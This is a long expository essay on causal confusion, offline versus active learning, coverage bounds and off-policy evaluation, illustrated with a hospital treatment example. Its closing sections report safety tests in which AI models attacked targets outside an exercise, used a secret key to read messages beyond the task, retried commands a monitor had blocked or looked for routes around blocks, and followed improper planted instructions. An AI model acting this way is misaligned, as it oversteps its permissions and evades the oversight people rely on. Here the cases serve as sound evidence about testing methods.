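An existing dataset can serve as the round of plain observation, but the other experiments require somebody to intervene. These totals are for the worst case, and sometimes records alone are enough to determine the direction of an arrow. For example, if infection and dehydration occur independently and both lower blood pressure, then among patients with low pressure, those who aren't dehydrated are more likely to have an infection, and that pattern identifies blood pressure as the shared effect.

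Eberhardt and colleagues make demanding assumptions. They exclude hidden common causes, feedback loops and biased selection of cases, and they assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent. In a hospital, unrecorded severity is a hidden common cause, and blood pressure and kidney function form a feedback loop because they influence each other over time. A hospital also can't randomise a patient's age. Each "experiment" is a whole trial with many patients, and how many fewer patients a learner would need if it chose its own tests is a separate question. The small totals are best read as showing that experiments can be combined efficiently, since a real hospital would need many more.

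### Clones that follow the wrong cue

Cloning raises a causal question even though the software only has to do what the doctors did. The doctors acted on some of the facts in the file and ignored others, and a clone has to work out which facts they acted on. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that clones can get this wrong. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, write that a confused clone typically has a low error on the expert's records but performs poorly once it is in control.

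One common version is called the copycat problem. In a 72-hour stay, doctors might start a drug once and stop it once. A clone that repeats whatever happened in the previous hour agrees with them in 70 of the 72 hours, or 97% of the time. But if it is used to treat a new patient who has not been given the drug, it never starts it. The copycat therefore fails in the first hour that the patient needs the drug, even if the patient is typical, whereas an ordinary clone's errors build up over a stay.

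*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarises De Haan and colleagues' remedy in three steps. The software first separates its observations into distinct features. It then learns a policy that can work from any combination of them (ten features allow 1,024 combinations). Finally, it tests the policy in the environment to find which combination works. This third step is an experiment, so it needs either a simulator or real patients. De Haan and colleagues had tested the remedy only in simplified, artificial settings.

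Pfrommer and colleagues replace the last step with control over the starting conditions. Their method needs no rewards or further questions to the expert, and under certain assumptions it never discards a feature that the expert used. They tested it on two simulated control tasks. A simulator can start a patient in any condition, which is impossible on a ward. The copycat paper's remedy works entirely offline, but only because its researchers knew beforehand that the previous action was the misleading feature. If the hospital knew which feature was misleading, it could delete that column or otherwise keep the clone from relying on it. When the misleading feature is unknown, some form of experiment is the more dependable way to find it.

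A similar confusion affects models that predict the world. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that generates the next moments of a Minecraft game from a player's actions. Such models can produce convincing video while ignoring the action. If players in the training data rarely look up while walking, for example, the model may show an ordinary walk when the command is to look up. Miao and colleagues ran several actions in the simulator from exactly the same moment, then trained the model to distinguish the result of the chosen action from the most similar alternative. This raised the share of combined movement and camera commands that the model followed correctly from 39% to 43%. Before any training on the simulator, it was 24%.

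Hospital records can't supply such replays. Miao and colleagues measured only a modest improvement on difficult Minecraft scenes. They also found smaller camera errors on images from outside the game, and suggest that the model had learned how actions cause changes. Following commands better is consistent with that, but it could also come from more varied training examples.

### When a system treats its own actions as evidence

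A different error appears when a model trained to continue records starts making the decisions. Ortega and colleagues (2021) call this error a delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In the severity example, an order for the drug in the file is evidence about the patient, because the doctor who wrote it had seen how ill the patient was. 80% of patients with such an order are severe cases.

Now the model writes the orders. It has no data on severity, so it imitates the file by ordering the drug for a random half of the patients. When it has ordered the drug, it continues the record as though a doctor had placed the order, and it puts the chance of a severe infection at 80%, although the true chance is still 50%. It therefore predicts that 58% of these patients will recover, when 70% will, and it may send people to intensive care because of an order it placed at random.

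The remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions. After ordering the drug, the model should keep its estimate of the chance that the infection is severe at 50%, and change it only in response to what happens next. If the patient doesn't recover, the estimate should rise to 83%, whereas a deluded model's would be 95%.

To calculate this, the model needs to know what causes what. Ortega and colleagues show that a sequence model can learn to handle its actions correctly if a teacher supplies the right training signals. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that this requires an expert available during training, so a file of old demonstrations isn't enough.

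Delusions of this kind depend on a hidden confounder. If the model could read the severity in the file, the doctor's order would add no information about it. Ortega and colleagues expect that delusions would not cause much trouble in many practical domains. The problem also doesn't arise during training in a simulator, because the learner chooses actions without knowing the hidden severity, so its records will show no link between the two. Language models are more exposed during pretraining, because writers often know things that their text leaves out.

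### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal world model, whatever its design or training method. Such a model predicts what would happen under interventions, as well as what tends to occur together. A hospital might accept software that has learned only associations if it works well, but the hospital can't expect it to keep working well when conditions change in many different ways.

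They consider distribution shifts, meaning differences between the situations in training and those in use. In their example, a doctor transfers to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't learn from scratch by making random decisions and watching the results. To do well immediately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

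The proof works by reconstructing the model from the agent's choices. Suppose software must guess whether an infection is severe, with no information about the individual patient, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An examiner describes a ward where a preventive measure makes the infection mild with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. If p is the usual share of severe cases, the share on this ward is (1 − q)p. The best guess switches from "severe" to "mild" when that falls below one half, at

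q = 1 − 1 / (2p)

If the software switches at q = 0.375, the examiner can calculate that p is 0.8. The examiner then adds that everyone on the ward has taken a fever-reducing drug. If this moves the switching point, the software is choosing as if fever causes severity; otherwise it is not. Richens and Everitt show that enough such questions reveal the whole causal graph of the variables that affect the score, along with its probabilities.

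The first theorem assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. The second allows some regret, which is the amount by which an agent's average score falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. A third theorem proves the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find a policy with low regret after any of these changes.

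Several assumptions limit what follows for the hospital:

- The agent must cope with every local change to every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of these changes. A local change resets or shifts one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unknown changes is harder.
- The best policy must depend on the state of the world, and the theorems leave out a negligible set of finely balanced cases.
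- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. Guessing a diagnosis qualifies, but treating a patient doesn't.

Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the world, because they use the last assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. But these theorems don't cover treatment. Software that faces only a few kinds of change may also need only a partial causal model, or associations that happen to hold on the wards that use it.

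Together with the hierarchy theorem, this result limits what offline training can achieve. If the training data are compatible with several causal graphs, no training method can produce an agent that is robust to all these changes, because anyone could recover the correct graph from such an agent, and the data don't determine it. In Richens and Everitt's two-variable example, a learner with unlimited records of fever and infection generally can't tell which causes the other without further assumptions. Data from the new ward could help, even without diagnoses, because if a measure that prevents infections also makes fever rarer, infection causes fever. A developer who claims that a system trained on fixed data will cope with any change should therefore be able to say where its causal knowledge came from.

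### Learning from other people's experiments

One source of causal information in a fixed dataset is the experiments that people have already done. Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises a property of observed data, whatever that property is, stays on the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data a learner receives passively need not be merely observational. The results in a scientific paper, for example, come from an experiment even if the learner only reads them. Internet text contains many such results, along with everyday accounts of people changing something and watching what happened, such as a programmer tracking down a fault.

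If the hospital's file included the trial of 180 patients and marked which records came from it, the software could learn the drug's true effect without treating anyone. Without those labels, the trial records would be pooled with the 1,000 ordinary ones. Recovery would then be 59.8% with the drug and 60.2% without it, and the drug would still look slightly harmful.

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a learner can learn to experiment from records alone. They built small artificial worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and a new random causal graph. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from these records, without acting in any world during training.

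D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any training world, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test worlds. The network, now making its own interventions, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value so far or relying on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network experimented on only those five, including in combinations it had never seen in training.

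Explanations mattered more in complicated tasks. In one, the network saw an image of coloured shapes and had to learn whether colour, shape or texture earned the reward. It could experiment by changing an object's features with a "magic wand". Networks that also learned to predict short explanations of each result did better than networks that didn't. In a separate test, the rewarded object always differed from the others in all three features at once, so the examples didn't show which feature earned the reward. The networks later chose objects by the feature mentioned in their training explanations, such as shape or texture.

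Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. Four worked examples covered two of the three features, and the model had to discover that the third was relevant. It generalised only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with carefully chosen help. Chinchilla is several generations old, and current models also learn by acting in closed environments, so its dependence on such help is weak evidence of how much they would need.

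The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. The training data came from an expert that experimented perfectly, and there was so much of it that the network never saw the same episode twice. Hospital files contain few such demonstrations. The causal graphs were small and had no feedback, and the possible experiments were few and safe. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that train by acting to develop more robust causal strategies, and they don't claim that passive learning removes the problem of confounders.

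In the five-variable worlds, the network also had to intervene during the test, because observing was not enough. It had learned how to find out what causes what, but it still had to do so in each new world. If the hospital's software learned the same skill offline, its first real experiments would be on patients, after release. The hospital could prevent that by letting the software propose trials and having its doctors decide whether to run them.

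## How much data a learner saves by choosing its own experiments

Ordinary records can answer some questions if the hospital waits long enough, but software that proposes its own trials may need far fewer patients. Suppose a drug is safe below a threshold dose and harmful above it, and the threshold is the same for everyone. The hospital measures doses on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

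A learner that chooses its tests can begin at 0.5. If that dose does harm, the learner tries 0.25 next, and otherwise it tries 0.75. Each test halves the range in which the threshold can lie. After ten tests the range is 1/1,024 wide, slightly under 0.001.

A learner with a file of randomly chosen doses can only place the threshold between the highest safe dose and the lowest harmful one in the file. With n records, that gap averages about 2/n, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 records.

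| Precision wanted | Tests, if the learner chooses them | Records at random doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | about 20 |
| 0.01 | 7 | about 200 |
| 0.001 | 10 | about 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | about 20,000 |

Researchers call this kind of choice active learning. On simple problems like this one, it reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), according to a survey of the field cited in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

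The ten tests save data, but on average five of the doses will be harmful. If the threshold is at 0.1, the first patient gets five times the safe amount. The hospital could instead start near zero and raise the dose by 0.001 at a time. Only the last patient would then get a harmful dose, and it would be only slightly above the threshold, but the search would take about 500 tests on average.

### When choosing helps less

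Halving relies on every test giving the right answer. If one result in five is wrong, the learner can give each dose to 15 patients and use the majority result. It then has about a 96% chance of getting all ten steps right, but it needs 150 patients.

Real patients also differ, so the share who react badly rises gradually with the dose. Suppose that share is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − m)))

where x is the dose and m is the dose at which half of patients react. The share climbs from 12% to 88% as the dose goes from 0.1 below m to 0.1 above it. Assume the learner knows how steep the curve is and only has to find m. The most informative dose is m itself, and even if every test were there, the learner would need about 10,000 patients for a standard error of 0.001. Random doses would take about 50,000. The saving has shrunk from two-hundredfold to fivefold, and on this curve it stays fivefold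 however much precision the hospital wants.

Choosing experiments can also help very little when there are many things to vary. Suppose a patient can get any combination of ten drugs, and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations is harmful. On average, a learner that tries a new combination each time finds the harmful one after about 512 tests, while a learner given random records needs about 1,024. Each safe result rules out only one combination, so the learner that chooses saves tests only by avoiding repeats. With 20 drugs, both numbers are about a thousand times larger.

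Choosing experiments saves little data when existing records already cover the relevant range. If a hospital can measure doses only to the nearest 0.01, it needs no further tests once it has a few hundred records of randomly chosen doses. But doctors don't choose doses at random. If the threshold is 0.6 and no doctor has ever given a dose above 0.3, even a million records show only that the threshold is somewhere between 0.3 and 1.

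### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how well a dataset includes the situations and actions that the trained policy will meet or choose. One common measure compares how often the new policy would reach a situation and take an action there with how often that pair appears in the data:

C = the largest value, over all s and a, of P(s, a under the new policy) / P(s, a in the data)

If the new policy would give drug B to severely ill patients in 10% of all hours, and this happens in only 0.1% of the records, C is at least 100. If it happens in none of the records, C is infinite.

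With millions of possible situations, no file can include them all, so software describes each one by a list of d numbers called features, such as the patient's age and the dose. The simplest value estimate multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a)

Coverage can then mean only that the features vary enough in the data to determine every weight. That is sufficient for a single prediction. If the formula is correct, a moderate number of records with this variation gives accurate predictions even for patients unlike those in the file.

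### Why good features and varied data can still fail

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove that the same two conditions are not enough for sequences of decisions. Even when the formula can represent the value of every policy exactly and the features vary as evenly as possible in the data, some problems require any method to use on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate how good a policy is, where H is the number of steps.

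Their proof uses a small artificial world. With 20 features and ten steps, it works like this:

1. Each step has ten ordinary situations and one special one. The records cover the ordinary ones evenly, with both available actions, but never include the special one.
2. The features of the special situation are a blend of the ordinary ones. The blend makes its value √10, or about 3.2, times the value of taking the first action in an ordinary situation.
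3. That first action leads to the special situation of the next step, so values grow by a factor of √10 with every step back from the end.
4. At the last step, an ordinary situation pays 1 or −1. The average payment is either exactly 0 or 0.00001.

Over ten steps, the factor of √10 compounds to 100,000. A policy that starts in the special situation is therefore worth either 0 or 1, depending on whether a payment of 1 occurs 50% or 50.0005% of the time. Telling these two rates apart takes about ten billion records. A learner that could run the policy would need to run it only once, because the total reward would be either 0 or 1.

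Wang and colleagues also give two conditions under which fixed data are enough. The first is that the policy leads to situations much like those in the file. They measure the mismatch at each step by a factor that is at least 1, and their limit on the squared error contains the product of these factors. Over a 72-hour stay, a factor of 1.01 per hour gives a product of about 2, a factor of 1.1 gives about 960, and a factor of 2 gives more than 10²¹. This growth is another reason to keep a policy close to the doctors' records. The second condition, which the hospital would find hard to check, is that the formula stays exact after a Bellman update, whatever weights it starts from.

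One objection is that somebody should have recorded the special situation, so Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considers the best possible fixed dataset. An imaginary helper designs it, knowing every world the learner might be in but not which one is real. Each test returns the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next, as if it had been repeated infinitely often. The only restriction is that the helper must choose all the tests before seeing any results.

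In one of Zanette's problems, the learner can take a safe option worth 0.5 or pick a direction in a space with many dimensions. Nearly every direction gives no immediate reward. In one version of the problem, directions in a narrow cone around an unknown direction w do give an immediate reward, and going straight along w is worth 1, while in the other version the cone gives no immediate reward either. To tell the versions apart, the dataset must include a test inside the cone. With 12 features and γ at 0.99, Zanette's bound is more than 600,000 tests, and every two more features multiply it by about 13.

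A learner that sees each result before choosing the next test needs 12 tests. In this world, its chance of reaching a second decision depends on how close its chosen direction is to w. The learner works out w from the first 11 results and tests that direction in the twelfth. As with halving, it saves tests by using earlier results to choose the next one.

These theorems describe worst cases. They prove that good features and varied records are not always enough, but in both researchers' worlds, the records miss exactly the information that matters most. A drug's effect usually changes gradually with the dose, so records of nearby doses are informative, whereas in Zanette's world nearby records reveal nothing about the reward in the cone. Fixed data also work well when there are few enough situations to record all of them many times. Some problems are impossible for interactive learners too,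 and Zanette cites earlier work that constructs examples. Experiments would be needed to find out how much a particular hospital would lose by relying on fixed data.

### A passive learner with an active learner's data

In 1963, the psychologists Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed normal vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) applies the same design to software that plays Atari games.

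Fujimoto and colleagues found that, on a simulated robot, a passive network trained on an active network's records fell behind it. Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the experiment on 57 games. They started two networks of the same design from different random weights. The active network played the game, and both trained on its records in the same order. The passive network generally failed to learn properly from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average.

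The researchers then tested whether overestimated values caused the passive network's failure. When they trained it towards the active network's value estimates, the overestimates went away, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that the Bellman update makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

The passive learner seems to do worse because of its network's estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data. A good player mostly repeats the same moves, so the records contain little about the alternatives. The passive learner did relatively better when the active one made more random moves, and extra training on the same data made the passive learner worse. When the passive network used the active network's layers for all but its last layer, it did just as well as the active one, probably because it had less room to make wrong estimates.

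In one test, the researchers froze a network that already played well and trained a copy of it on the frozen network's games. Although the copy started with the same weights, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. A hospital that used an ordinary value-based method to keep training a good policy on that policy's own records could therefore make the policy worse.

When passive networks got 10–20% of their training data from their own play, the gap became much smaller, and with half it disappeared. These experiments mostly used a standard algorithm, Double DQN, without the pessimism that specialised offline methods add. They show why such methods are necessary but provide less evidence of how well those methods work.

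### How little practice repairs the loss

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with a more modern method, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. In principle, this should suit offline training, because how an environment works doesn't depend on who is acting in it. They ran about 2,000 experiments on 31 tasks, including simulated walking robots, robot arms and small video games.

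One passive agent trained on everything an active agent had recorded over a million steps, and another received the same data in the original order. Both generally did worse than the active agent, although the first passive agent sometimes learned faster early on because it had successful attempts to study from the start.

In a simple maze, for example, the active agent reached the goal and both passive agents failed. A typical location on the active agent's route appeared 650 times in the data, compared with about 55 and 37 times for the passive agents' routes. The passive agents' policies had exploited errors in their learned models and led them to places that the active agent seldom visited. Their models were unreliable there, so the passive agents made more bad moves.

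Passive agents did even worse when the researchers trained them on only the second half of the active agent's records, in which it was already good at the task. They did better with records from an agent that sought out surprises, and generally outperformed the agent that had collected them. On hard tasks such as making a four-legged robot run, however, much of this exploration was irrelevant, and rewarding a mixture of exploration and success worked better.

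Chen and colleagues also let passive agents collect some data of their own, and an amount equal to 10% of the original dataset was enough to match the active agent. The researchers then tried collecting data only when necessary. Every 5,000 steps, the software compared the model's prediction errors on the agent's current behaviour with its errors on the stored data. If the current errors were more than 1.35 times as large, the agent collected another 2,000 steps of data. This achieved similar results with an average of 5.67% extra data. In the examples they give, the figure ranged from 0.5% for a version of *Space Invaders* to 9.8% for a robot arm that picks up objects.

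The 5.67% excludes the interaction used for checking. Each check ran the agent for four episodes in the environment, for a total of 800 episodes over a million steps. If an episode lasted 500 steps, the checks would take 400,000 steps, about seven times as many as the agent added to its data. The researchers say that checking less often would reduce this extra interaction, and that a check without any interaction would be better still. In a simulator the extra episodes take only computing time, but in a hospital each one would mean treating a patient with a policy that might be failing.

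Even 10% can be a lot. At a hospital with a million recorded patient-hours, it would mean that the software chose the treatment for 100,000 hours, or about 1,400 three-day stays. The results on simulated tasks suggest that a learner needs its own experience mainly to correct its own mistakes, and that other people's records can supply most of the other data it needs, but they give no reason to expect the same percentage on a ward.

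### Choosing which examples to learn from

An active learner in these experiments gathers useful data as a by-product of trying to win. A learner can also look for its weaknesses on purpose. Miao and colleagues did this with their Minecraft model.

The researchers ran 32 copies of the game at once. In each, the software tried eight random actions from the same moment and measured how badly the model predicted each result. Always selecting the hardest example made training unstable, so the researchers separated the difficulty of the scene from the difficulty of the action, and paired hard scenes with easy actions and easy scenes with hard ones. The game then continued from the selected action, and the model trained on the result.

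With randomly selected examples, the model followed 35.6% of combined movement and camera commands correctly. With chosen examples it followed 39.3%, and the error in the camera's rotation fell by about a fifth.

This improvement is real but small next to the threshold example. It also compares the quality of the two models after the same number of training steps, so it doesn't show how many examples choosing saved. Choosing also required extra simulation, since the game had to run eight short trials to select one.

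### Language models that practise on their own answers

Preference tuning of language models involves a similar choice between old data and fresh practice. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for training on fixed pairs of answers, which can come from any source. GRPO requires answers from the current model. It scores a group of answers to the same request and makes the better ones more likely.

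A fixed file of pairs can go out of date during training. Suppose the hospital tunes a model to write discharge letters, using pairs of letters from last year's model, which often left out the dose. Training soon removes that fault. If the new model then starts inventing follow-up appointments, the file contains no example of this mistake for DPO to use in correcting it. If the model instead writes new letters during training and a grader ranks them, letters with invented appointments can appear among the rejected answers.

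*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies the range between offline and online training. One copy of the model generates answers while a second copy is trained, and after every s updates the first copy receives the second's latest weights. When s is 1, the newest model generates every answer and the method is fully online. Setting s to 100 would refresh the first copy about ten times in a run of 1,000 updates, whereas ordinary offline DPO never refreshes it. The paper cites earlier work in which iterative DPO, which refreshes the model even less often than in the s = 100 example, frequently outperformed offline DPO.

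That fits the results from games and robots, but the comparison is limited because a pretrained language model has already learned from an enormous variety of text, while a passive Atari player has learned only from what one other player did. The paper also leaves open how well GRPO works with answers from an older version of the model, because the theory for that case is unclear.

All these gains come from data the learner produced inside the laboratory. The Atari games, the robots and Minecraft ran on the researchers' computers, and a language model can write practice answers without an internet connection. The experiments therefore support closed-environment training over fixed-data training. They don't show that a learner needs live access, because none of them compared practice in a copy of the world with practice in the world itself.

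### Will learners that choose their own data win?

Gwern's essay contrasts "tool AIs", which only give people information, with "agent AIs", which act by themselves. Some people have proposed building only tools, for safety. Gwern thinks this would be unstable because agents would be more useful than tools and would also become more intelligent, so they would outcompete them.

The claim about usefulness is that customers want things done and waiting for a person's approval is slow. If a doctor's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even instant software can only double the speed. This creates pressure to remove the doctor from the decision, but that pressure has little to do with how the software learned. A hospital could train a system entirely offline, freeze it and then let it act without approval.

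Gwern argues that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from, which is directly relevant to offline training. An agent can always decide not to act, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. Gwern adds two conditions: the agent must have enough data to learn when acting helps, and it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses.

Some of the evidence supports this. Gwern argues that records from experts leave dangerous gaps because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the data contain no examples of them. Chen and colleagues' results with expert data are consistent with that. The passive Atari players also did badly without practice of their own.

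But most of the choices that Gwern lists don't require contact with the outside world. A system can decide which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, which stored examples to study or how to design its own network, all on a sealed computer. One of the essay's main examples is AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go and then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Self-play is closed-environment training, so the argument is strong against a developer who uses only fixed data but much weaker against one with a good simulator.

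The argument regains its force where no simulator contains the answer. Suppose two companies sell treatment software, and only one runs trials on patients. That company may learn within months that a drug helps severe cases, while the drug still appears harmful in its competitor's records. The competitor can wait for someone to publish the result, or run a trial with a frozen system and retrain afterwards. Either would reduce the advantage of learning live, though the competitor might lose customers in the meantime.

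The proof that agents can't be worse also covers only final performance. It leaves out the harm done during exploration, which on a hospital ward falls on the patients. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, and that agents take more computing power to train and can need either more or less data overall.

Levine agrees that acting teaches a system how the world works, but he draws a more moderate conclusion. He thinks live data collection is hard to combine with the large, varied datasets that made other kinds of machine learning succeed. He proposes learning from existing records first, then adding some active practice to get the best performance. Chen and colleagues' passive agents needed relatively little practice of their own, which fits his proposal better than the view that only constant experimenters can succeed.

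Competition between developers will provide a further test. If models trained in sealed environments keep up with those trained on live systems, including on long tasks that involve current information and real people, the strong version of Gwern's claim will look doubtful. If they fall behind, researchers will still need to check whether sealed training was the cause, because developers also differ in computing power, data and simulator quality.

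## Testing the frozen system before release

A developer eventually has to stop training a system, freeze its weights and decide whether people can use it, whatever data it learned from. The hospital can test its frozen policy on old records and simulated patients, and it can invite outsiders to try to make the policy fail. These tests support different conclusions, and a developer can easily overstate what any one of them shows.

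### Estimating performance from old records

Off-policy evaluation costs no patient anything, so the hospital can start there. To keep the numbers simple, let a stay score 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The basic method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to stays in which the doctors happened to act as the new policy would have:

V = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

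Here n is the number of stays, Gᵢ is the score of stay i, and Π multiplies the ratios for all the decisions in that stay. If the new policy makes some choice twice as often as the doctors did, stays with that choice are half as common in the file as they would be under the new policy, so each counts double. The estimate is right on average if the hospital knows the doctors' probabilities and the doctors sometimes made each choice the new policy would make.

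An estimate that is right on average is little help when stays are long. Suppose a stay involves 20 decisions between two treatments, the doctors chose each treatment half the time, and the new policy never chooses at random. Each decision on which the doctor and the policy agree doubles the stay's weight, and any disagreement reduces it to zero. Only one stay in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, matches the policy throughout. A file of a million stays has about a 39% chance of containing no match, which makes the estimate 0. If it contains exactly one and that patient recovered, the estimate is 1.05, though a recovery rate can't exceed 1.

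Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. But if only one stay matches, the estimate is just that patient's outcome.

Importance sampling works much better for a policy whose choices resemble the doctors'. If the doctors make the same choice as the policy 95% of the time, about 36% of stays match throughout, and each matching stay has a weight of only 2.8. The method is therefore most informative about the policies that would change treatment least. Unrecorded severity is also a problem here, because the formula relies on the file containing everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

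A model-based estimate avoids the shortage of matching stays. The hospital can fit a model to its records and run the new policy on simulated patients. Or it can estimate Q for the new policy by using the policy's own next choice in the Bellman update instead of the maximum. Either way, every stay contributes to the estimate, but the model may be wrong, and simulating more patients won't correct it. The hospital should fit this model to records kept out of training. Otherwise, the test may repeat the errors that the policy learned to exploit.

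A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the matching records to correct it. For a single decision, it is the average over all records of

Q(s, π_new(s)) + w · (G − Q(s, a))

Suppose the policy would give everyone a drug, the doctors gave it half the time, and 70% of the patients who got it recovered. The model wrongly predicts 60%. Each record with the drug has a weight of 2, and recovery in those records is 0.10 higher than predicted on average. They make up half the file, so the correction is 0.10 and the doubly robust estimate is 0.70, which is correct. Now suppose the model is right but the hospital believes the doctors gave the drug only 40% of the time. Importance sampling alone would give 0.875. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.70, because the average prediction error is zero and multiplying it by the wrong weight still gives zero. The estimate is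 therefore correct if either the model or the weights are right. Over 20 decisions the weights still multiply, so a policy that chooses very differently from the doctors remains hard to judge.

To decide whether to release a policy, the hospital needs a lower limit on its score as well as a best guess. Hoeffding's inequality gives one if the hospital multiplies the amount subtracted by the largest possible weight. For the policy that matches the doctors half the time, that means subtracting about 1,280 from a score that can't exceed 1, even with a million stays, compared with 0.11 with 1,000 stays for the policy that matches them 95% of the time. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues developed tighter high-confidence lower limits by capping very large weighted scores before averaging them. No score is negative, so capping can't raise the average, and the lower limit stays valid. The amount subtracted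 then depends on the cap instead of the largest weight.

If the lower limit is higher than the doctors' own recovery rate, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy would do better on average for patients like those in the file. This holds if the hospital chose the policy before looking at the result. If it tries 20 policies that are all worse than the doctors, one may well pass by luck. A good average can also hide a rare disaster. For example, a policy could save two more patients in every hundred but kill one in 10,000 in some new way.

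### Counting failures in a closed environment

The hospital needs many trials to look for rare disasters, and a closed environment can supply them. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, it completes n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the hospital can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

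With 30,000 clean trials, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A system that people use a million times a day could still fail 100 times a day without contradicting the test. Its true failure rate may be far lower, but showing that it fails at most once a day would take three million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 300 scenarios and produce 100 slightly different versions of each, they have 30,000 trials. But if failure depends mainly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to what 300 independent trials would give, and the limit rises to 1%.

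The trials also have to resemble real use. If 1% of real cases are of a kind that the test left out, the 30,000 trials put no limit on failures in those cases, so the overall rate could be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. Even a small difference between the test and real use can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Astra, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI gave the model difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. Testers who used only the explicit wording would have missed a failure rate 30 times as high.

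Developers can make trials resemble real use by building them from past tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then each wrote a new last turn, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, the user had only asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, but it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

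Changing only the last turn avoids the problem importance sampling has with long stays, because every recorded conversation is usable. But the simulation can't show how a model's own mistakes would affect the next hundred turns. The imitation was also imperfect. A judge model comparing simulated runs with the originals mistook Astra's for the real ones 42.6% of the time, whereas it would mistake a perfect imitation for the original 50% of the time.

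Astra's 34 flags amount to a rate of 0.063%, or about 630 flags a day if it handled a million tasks a day, although OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from the public's. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0.135%, but in an earlier simulation of the same kind it was 0.251%, or about 1 task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Such rates evidently depend on the choice of tasks and on the monitor, so comparing two models on the same tasks is more trustworthy than relying on either model's absolute rate.

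### Tests that look for trouble

Ordinary tasks seldom lead a system to do serious harm, so testers also look for failures by constructing situations that make them more likely. Because these stress tests raise the chance of failure, they don't measure how often failures happen in normal use.

OpenAI's tests for Astra used several kinds of temptation. In the table, the figures for the first three tests come from runs at the models' highest reasoning effort.

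| Situation | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor has just blocked a command | The model retries it or gets around the monitor | 5% | 0% |
| An error message or a content policy blocks the way | The model looks for another route | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise, with the answer also stored on a server outside it | The model attacks that server | 55.4% | 0% |
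| A message board with improper instructions | The model follows them | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have learned their answers. That makes them better evidence than a test the developer also used for training. But OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, and OpenAI did find violations when it simulated Codex tasks.

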